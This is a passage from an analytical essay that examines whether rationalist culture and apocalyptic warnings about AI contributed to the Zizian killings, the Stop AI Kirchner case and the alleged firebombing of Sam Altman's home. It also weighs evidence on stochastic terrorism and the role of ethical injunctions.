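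A commenter who shared the group's horror at factory farming raised a better objection. Persuading one person to stop eating meat would spare at least as many animals as killing one, and it's legal. The choice of victims is also odd if the aim was to help animals, since they included a landlord and someone's parents but no meat company executives. Anarchism fits Lind's case better, since he was a landlord trying to evict his tenants. But it doesn't explain why they would impale him with a sword instead of holding a rent strike, as other anarchists do. The group may have seen people as enemies for political reasons but come to see violence as a reasonable response for some other reason.

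### Snyder's letter to Yudkowsky

Rationalists can also point out that none of the alleged motives concerns AI. Bauman and Brown reported, from online posts and interviews, that Snyder, Teresa Youngblut and Michelle Zajko all seemed sympathetic to LaSota's ideas, including the need to stop AI from destroying humanity. But that sympathy doesn't show that fear of AI motivated the killings.

The longest statement by any of the accused on the subject is a letter Snyder dictated to a San Francisco Chronicle journalist in February 2025. SFist (2025) quoted much of it. Snyder called himself a student of Yudkowsky's and said the two had once discussed a proof by Snyder that later won a prize for AI alignment research, which addresses the problem of giving AI acceptable goals. Most of the letter urged Yudkowsky to accept that animals are people and stop eating them. Snyder thought this was "critical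 to saving the world". He wrote that if Yudkowsky had understood it sooner, Yudkowsky would have been more pessimistic about humanity and might have avoided starting the AI arms race.

In his letter, Snyder wrote about AI as part of a larger story about animals and the survival of the world. He didn't explain Lind's death there, and he refused to answer questions about his motives. He could have held all these views and still have killed Lind for the reason prosecutors give.

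Yudkowsky refused to read it. "Audience should not be a reward for crime," he told the Chronicle. He said that many people ask him to read their work and that he is usually too busy or tired, so reading a criminal's first would insult them. This is close to what his own theory advises, since nobody has a reason to use violence to get a hearing from him if it never works. But refusing also means he can't say much about what a self-described student took from his writing.

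### Brennan's study

The most substantial concession from inside the community came in August 2025, when the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan published a study in Asterisk of the community's dysfunctional groups. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups, including the Zizians, Leverage Research and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Brennan also spoke to people who remembered the community's early years. Brennan knew of perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless.

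Brennan put some of the blame on Yudkowsky's essays, which seemed to promise that readers could learn to think better, solve their problems and join a small elite shaping humanity's future. Brennan said that promise is false. People who badly need it to be true may look for someone who can deliver it. Many of those who ended up in these groups were poor, traumatized or mentally ill. Brennan noted that Yudkowsky shows little interest in leading a cult.

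The groups went wrong in different ways. Black Lotus depended heavily on its leader, who taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive one another. One former member found this teaching harder to recover from than the sexual and drug-related abuse. At Leverage, no one person was to blame. Its researchers tried to map how each person's goals and beliefs fit together, and spent many hours "debugging" one another. Brennan warned that someone could leave a partner because an exercise led them to conclude they weren't in love, when they were only briefly annoyed. Teams with a practical goal, such as starting a cryptocurrency, stayed much saner than those that mostly studied themselves.

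Academics often treat a cult's beliefs as excuses for its leader's control. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their groups the beliefs were the main problem. Brennan said the same of the Zizians, and was "unequivocal" that they attacked Lind and fought the police because they believed in always escalating when threatened. They had argued for this seriously for years. Brennan added that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she could hardly have coerced him.

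Brennan also wrote that anything said about the Zizians' inner life was "inherently speculative", because the group had no former members to interview. That caveat is hard to reconcile with the confident verdict, which Leslie (2025) quoted without it in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*. The point about Snyder is also weaker than it looks. Zajko did separate him from her friends in her jail letter, as VTDigger (2025) reported, but he had apparently planned to marry Youngblut, who was traveling with Bauckholt. Someone other than LaSota could have pressured him.

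Danielson, who has since spoken publicly as a former member, doubts that LaSota's ideas led to the killings. Danielson thinks other people in the circle applied them badly, and that LaSota was probably a moderate by comparison. But Danielson had left by then and admits to speculating. Several LessWrong users replied with violent passages from LaSota's writing. Brennan is hardly a neutral observer either, since the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. Those ties made the interviews unusually frank, but most were with people from one social world.

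Brennan is more persuasive about how ordinary rationalist habits can become dangerous. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything a belief implies and acting on it. They also admire "agency", which means pursuing goals even if this requires breaking the rules. Brennan credits these habits with the community's early warnings about COVID-19 and AI. But a new theory hasn't been tested by huge numbers of people, as conventional behavior has, and a mistake in decision theory matters much more when someone is deciding whether to draw a gun than when they are writing a dissertation.

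Jessica Taylor, who also knew people at Leverage, told Brennan that rationalists distrust mainstream ways of thinking and try to work things out for themselves. She said that some aren't smart enough to do this well, and that some "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

Belief in enormous stakes makes both habits riskier. Many people who fear AI doom lack the skills to get a job working on the problem, and Brennan thinks this leaves some of them desperate to join any project that might help. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that when everything seems to matter enormously, a gunfight with the police can feel like the same sort of event as an argument about the dishes. Salamon told the New York Times that the Zizians had come hoping to be "main characters", found that they weren't, and decided to be main characters anyway.

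The same belief can also help people. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early rationalist group house. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. His housemates helped him learn, and he now works as a programmer and gives to charity. Blume's case suggests that how people respond to such stakes depends a lot on the people around them.

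Brennan therefore advises people to have friends outside the movement, keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and leave if tense conversations about one another's feelings go on for hours. They should also distrust long chains of reasoning, especially ones that end in hurting somebody. Brennan says rationalists should be honest with newcomers about their chances of working in AI safety. Anyone whose friend joins a group that is going bad should stay in touch without making the friend defend it. Brennan also suggests talking more about ethical injunctions, which are rules against acts such as murder that hold even when there seems to be a very good argument for breaking them.

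An ethical injunction would have blocked the argument that deterrence justifies killing. It would have been less useful against LaSota's claim that a lawsuit could count as an attack, because someone who believes that can call a killing self-defense. The rule would also have to define what counts as an attack, and leave that judgment to someone other than the person who feels threatened.

### Bad luck or a defect?

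One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Defenders of the community often argue that any movement with thousands of members will eventually include a murderer.

A rough calculation shows why this answer is hard to dismiss. The recent American rate is roughly five homicides per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 5,000 people active as rationalists for ten years would commit two or three homicides. Prosecutors accuse people linked to the Zizians of directly killing four people. But 5,000 is only a guess, and well-educated people with technical jobs kill much less often than average. The four deaths also all involve one small circle, so they aren't four independent pieces of evidence about the movement.

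Counting groups makes more sense, but there is only one violent offshoot. If such groups appear independently at a steady rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so luck alone could explain why a similar movement had none. Counting Brennan's half-dozen strange groups instead would give a range of about 2 to 13, which is proportionally narrower and so more useful, but some of those groups did no harm.

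A commenter in Pace's thread proposed counting the people as dangerous as LaSota per 1,000 active members in many different movements, finding the movements with unusually few, and copying whatever protects them. No one seems to have published such a comparison. It would need the same definition of membership for every movement and an equally thorough search for bad cases, which is difficult when reporters have spent so long looking at the rationalists. It would also have to account for location. Brennan notes that plenty of Bay Area groups with no link to rationalism have become obsessed with their members' psychology, and another commenter said that the rationalists in Vienna had none of the Bay Area's craziness. If that were true of most other cities, Bay Area rents and social life would be more likely causes than the essays, which people read everywhere.

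## Whether apocalyptic talk of AI radicalizes people

Fear of AI is hard to find in the charges over the Zizian deaths but clear in two later cases in San Francisco. In November 2025 Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, renounced nonviolence and disappeared, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, locked down its offices. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan. Both men had said that AI would probably wipe out humanity. Critics cited the cases as evidence that such talk radicalizes people, leading them to accept or use violence for a cause.

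### Sam Kirchner and Stop AI

Kirchner first belonged to PauseAI, a movement founded in the Netherlands in 2023 that wants to halt the most advanced AI development by lawful means. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to use civil disobedience, and that Holly Elmore, who leads the separate PauseAI US, expelled them for it. In 2024 they started Stop AI, modeled on climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion. Its members blocked OpenAI's doors and let the police arrest them.

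The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt collected Kirchner's statements in her Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. In an October 2024 podcast, Kirchner said that activists didn't care about their criminal records because everyone might be dead soon. He was still asking the law to act at that point, and wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people.

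A year later, according to Stop AI, he assaulted another member who refused him access to the group's money. His statements also made the victim fear that he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. Stop AI expelled him, told the police and warned the companies. On November 21, the day he was due in court over the blockades, members found his home unlocked and empty. OpenAI told its staff to take off their badges when leaving and not to wear the company's logo. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". He was still missing in mid-April 2026, and no published report links him to an attack on an AI company.

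City Journal wrote that Kirchner and his group, Stop AI, had nearly everything needed "to create a righteous assassin", though it credited the group with alerting the police. Kirchner believed extinction was imminent and gave up on peaceful protest, but the assault was over money, and the threat is known only through other people's reports.

### The attack on Altman's home

The case against Moreno-Gama is much better documented. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) summarizes a criminal complaint alleging that he traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman. At about 4 a.m. on April 10, he allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail, which set fire to a gate. Within an hour, prosecutors say, he was hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and telling guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone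 inside. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning". According to the complaint, the document called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and admitted to an attempt on Altman's life. It also discussed "our impending extinction". Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, quoted a passage in which he allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, "then I must lead by example".

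The sources of his ideas about AI are unusually clear because journalists had interviewed him in January for the podcast *The Last Invention*. He told Longview Investigations that "the arguments of people like Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark, Connor Leahy" had drawn him in. Tegmark and Leahy are also prominent voices on AI risk. He found that the other side mostly had no good answers, which worried him. Asked whether humanity should prevent its extinction by any means necessary, he paused for a long time and declined to comment. Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make "much of a dent".

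Besides the AI writers, he was influenced by Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. In a private message he told one of the reporters that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". In the interview he said he disagreed with what Mangione did but found it interesting that many people had excused it. So although he got his belief that AI was deadly from people who oppose violence, the idea of shooting an executive came from a case unrelated to AI.

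Neither activist group had encouraged him. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages, and held no role. None of the messages openly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. In December 2025 he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." On Stop AI's forum he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it answered with a firm yes and that he then stopped posting. The rule doesn't seem to have changed his mind.

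Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. He faces a possible sentence of 19 years to life on the state charges, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, has said that he is autistic and called the incident a property crime at most. By July 8, she was saying that he had been in acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). As of that report, a preliminary hearing was set for August 19. The journalist who interviewed him in January thought him "earnest" and "cogent", but that was more than two months before the attack. If he was psychotic, what he had read could still have played a role, since delusions often draw on beliefs a person already has, but his case would be a poor guide to how other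 people respond to apocalyptic talk of AI.

Police also considered whether he had help. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

Other incidents from 2026 are weaker evidence that talk of doom radicalizes people. Two days after the firebombing, someone reportedly fired a gun near Altman's home, but police released the first suspects. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy) describes how, three days before the firebombing, someone fired into an Indianapolis councilman's home and left a note reading "no data centers", but people object to data centers for many reasons unrelated to extinction. *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the body bags that appeared there in July were a protest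 against OpenAI's military work. Wynd Kaufmyn, the Stop AI member whose jailing IBTimes UK covered in August in *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026), had locked OpenAI's doors, an act of ordinary civil disobedience.

### From warning to self-defense

Weiss-Blatt claims that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for attacks. She doesn't accuse Elmore or Yudkowsky of calling for any. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, similarly argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk, and so become readier to support or commit extreme acts. She compares this with the Islamic State, which has used visions of the end times to justify brutality.

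The comparison is loose, because the Islamic State orders its followers to kill and PauseAI prohibits violence. Abrams also wrote that LaSota embraced violence to stop AI, which none of the reported charges support. But her mechanism is plausible, and the usual reasoning about self-defense shows how it might work. Most people think killing can be justified to stop a deadly attack if someone is responsible for the attack, there is little time, and nothing milder would work. A speaker who says that AI will kill everyone is describing a deadly attack. Naming the executives identifies who is responsible, and a short deadline suggests there is no time for anything milder. Stop AI described OpenAI as engaged in the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". Reichstadter went further in September 2024, writing that if society took precautions in proportion to the danger, many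 AI developers "would have a bullet put through their head".

Some critics go further and argue that believing in AI doom logically leads to violence, so anyone who believes in it and stays peaceful is insincere or inconsistent. AI safety advocates usually reply that an attack would not work, because several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, they can replace an executive, and only governments could stop all of them.

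The reply that "it almost certainly won't work" is not enough if the listener is counting expected lives, as in the argument from urgency. Even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would then be worth 8,000 lives. Moreno-Gama had himself said that one person would achieve little, but he seems to have got around the problem by hoping to inspire others.

More importantly, an attack could make extinction more likely. The podcast host John Sherman, who had interviewed Kirchner, publicly begged him not to use violence because it would "fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". If an attack also had a two-in-a-million chance of wrecking an effort at regulation that would otherwise have succeeded, the expected result would be a net loss of 8,000 lives. But nobody can estimate chances of one or two in a million for something like this, and anyone doing the calculation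 can get either answer by changing a guess.

This is a good reason for ethical injunctions, the rules against acts such as murder that Brennan wanted rationalists to talk about more. Yudkowsky had argued for them in 2008. He thought people evolved to find excellent reasons for doing what they already want to do, so someone who finds a convincing argument for murder should suspect the argument. A person can keep such a rule while believing that everyone is about to die, so belief in doom does not entail violence. But a believer without the rule has only a very fragile calculation to rely on when deciding whether violence is justified.

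### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

Critics who say that Yudkowsky has called for violence usually cite an essay he published in TIME in March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little. He predicted that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under current conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

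In the disputed passage, he wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted them to fear a breach of the ban more than a war between nations, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such a breach.

Yudkowsky's essay is not incitement under American law. *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision, allows the government to punish advocacy only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Yudkowsky was addressing governments about how to enforce a treaty that did not exist. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, defends the essay by arguing that Yudkowsky was proposing international law, and that laws are backed by force. States sometimes use force this way, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi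 nuclear reactor in 1981. People who approved of that raid were not inviting anyone to attack physicists in their homes. The UN Security Council still condemned it, and one can likewise reject Yudkowsky's proposal as dangerous foreign policy without treating it as a call for terrorism.

However, a reader of the essay could accept that the danger justifies bombing, conclude that governments will never act, and wonder why private citizens should hold back. Yudkowsky did not address that question in TIME. He had written about ethical injunctions long before, and he has since condemned the attack on Altman's home, but a 19-year-old who came to the subject through videos might easily have missed both. In the remarks that Longview Investigations quoted, Moreno-Gama credited Yudkowsky's arguments in general and did not mention the essay.

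### Stochastic terrorism

Weiss-Blatt's charge resembles stochastic terrorism, the idea that hostile public speech can make it statistically likely that some unknown listener will commit violence, even if the speaker never calls for it.

Suppose ten million people hear a warning, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of attacking someone over it. The chance of at least one attack is about 63 percent, even though practically every listener is harmless. An attack would also be likely if the warning had no effect and one listener was going to attack somebody anyway. To show that the warning did harm, researchers would have to know how often similar people who never heard it turn violent.

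The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many rationalists read, has argued against blaming speakers in this way. In a 2025 essay on whether calling politicians fascists invites violence, he pointed out that three claims cannot all be true: that many Americans are fascists, that fascists are acceptable targets for violence, and that political violence in America is currently unacceptable. He wanted people to give up the second, because if they gave up the first, nobody could call a politician a fascist even when it was true.

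His argument applies easily to AI. Someone can say that a company is endangering everyone and also that nobody may attack its staff. A rule against the first claim would forbid accurate warnings about any lethal product, and would have to be stricter for more lethal products. It would also cover AI companies' own warnings. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* put much of the blame on AI executives, who had spent years advertising the dangers of their own technology. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world".

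Alexander's argument doesn't settle whether the warnings raise the risk. A true statement can still be dangerous to make, and a speaker might want to know how dangerous.

### What the research can tell

No study seems to have tested whether warnings about AI extinction make people more willing to use violence. The closest research concerns the false theory that 5G caused COVID-19, which led people in Britain to set fire to phone masts and abuse telecom engineers in the spring of 2020. Jolley and Paterson (2020), in *Pylons Ablaze*, surveyed 601 Britons and found that those who believed the theory were angrier, and that angrier people were more ready to justify violence and to say they might commit it. The association was strongest among the most paranoid, which fits the critics' claims about vulnerable listeners. But the survey measured everything at once, so it can't rule out that people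 already inclined to violence were drawn to the theory.

*Fueling the Fire* (Kalmoe, 2014) reports experiments in which mildly violent metaphors in political messages, such as talk of fighting, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. If that applies to AI, describing a danger as "attempted murder" is riskier than describing the same danger as "extinction risk".

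Both studies measured attitudes, which predict action poorly. In four survey experiments with 4,904 participants, Westwood and colleagues (2022) found that inattentive respondents and vague questions greatly inflate the apparent support for partisan violence in America. Earlier estimates were typically around 18.5 percent, while theirs was 2.9 percent. Even 2.9 percent of American adults is more than seven million people, and almost none of them ever attack anyone. Abrams herself cited a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans thought they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, so expecting the apocalypse must be far from sufficient to cause violence.

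Other movements with very high stakes have produced a lot of sabotage and few killings. Carson, LaFree and Dugan (2012) examined 1,069 crimes by radical environmentalists and animal rights activists in the United States between 1970 and 2007 and found that nearly all were attacks on property. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people over 17 years, is the obvious exception among opponents of technology. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it is easy to confuse people who want to destroy technology with those who want to regulate or pause it. He thought ignoring the second group could feed resentment, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

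The evidence is mixed on whether violence discredits a cause, an argument many advocates rely on. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protests for causes including animal rights. Extreme tactics, such as vandalism or blocking highways, lowered support for the movements that used them. But Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found in two experiments with 2,772 participants that a radical faction made people more favorable to a moderate one in the same movement, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy much the same about AI, saying the movement was gaining leverage even as people condemned its fringe.

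An advocate who opposes violence only because it backfires therefore has a weak case. But the second result holds only if the public can tell the factions apart, and after the firebombing some commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist" based on his 34 messages.

### What speakers owe their listeners

PauseAI argues that frightened people will look for something to do whether or not anyone organizes them, and that without peaceful movements they would be isolated and desperate. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, wants to "give people something other than violence to do". This argument is plausible for most members, and Stop AI was able to warn the police about Kirchner because it knew him. But Kirchner was a founder of the group, and years of peaceful organizing did not keep him committed to peaceful methods.

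OpenAI staff disagreed about how critics should talk about AI. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in an interview after the attack that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible". Jason Wolfe, who works there on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied that it was bad to lump all critics together as doomers or to suggest that they keep their concerns to themselves. Wolfe softened his criticism of Lehane after reading the full interview.

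Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about risks while avoiding "doomerism". That advice is useful for people who exaggerate, but not much help to speakers who have studied the question and sincerely expect extinction, since they could only sound less alarming by misleading people. They can still warn of the danger without calling engineers murderers or giving a date with more confidence than the evidence allows. They can also easily explain, in the same talk or video, why private violence is wrong even if the warning is correct.

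Weiss-Blatt would probably not be satisfied, because people would still be told that everyone may soon die, and she thinks that message is the problem. Someone who considers extinction a fantasy will object to spreading the message if it leads to even one firebombing, while someone who puts the chance of extinction at just 10 percent will worry much more that the public will hear a softened warning and do nothing.
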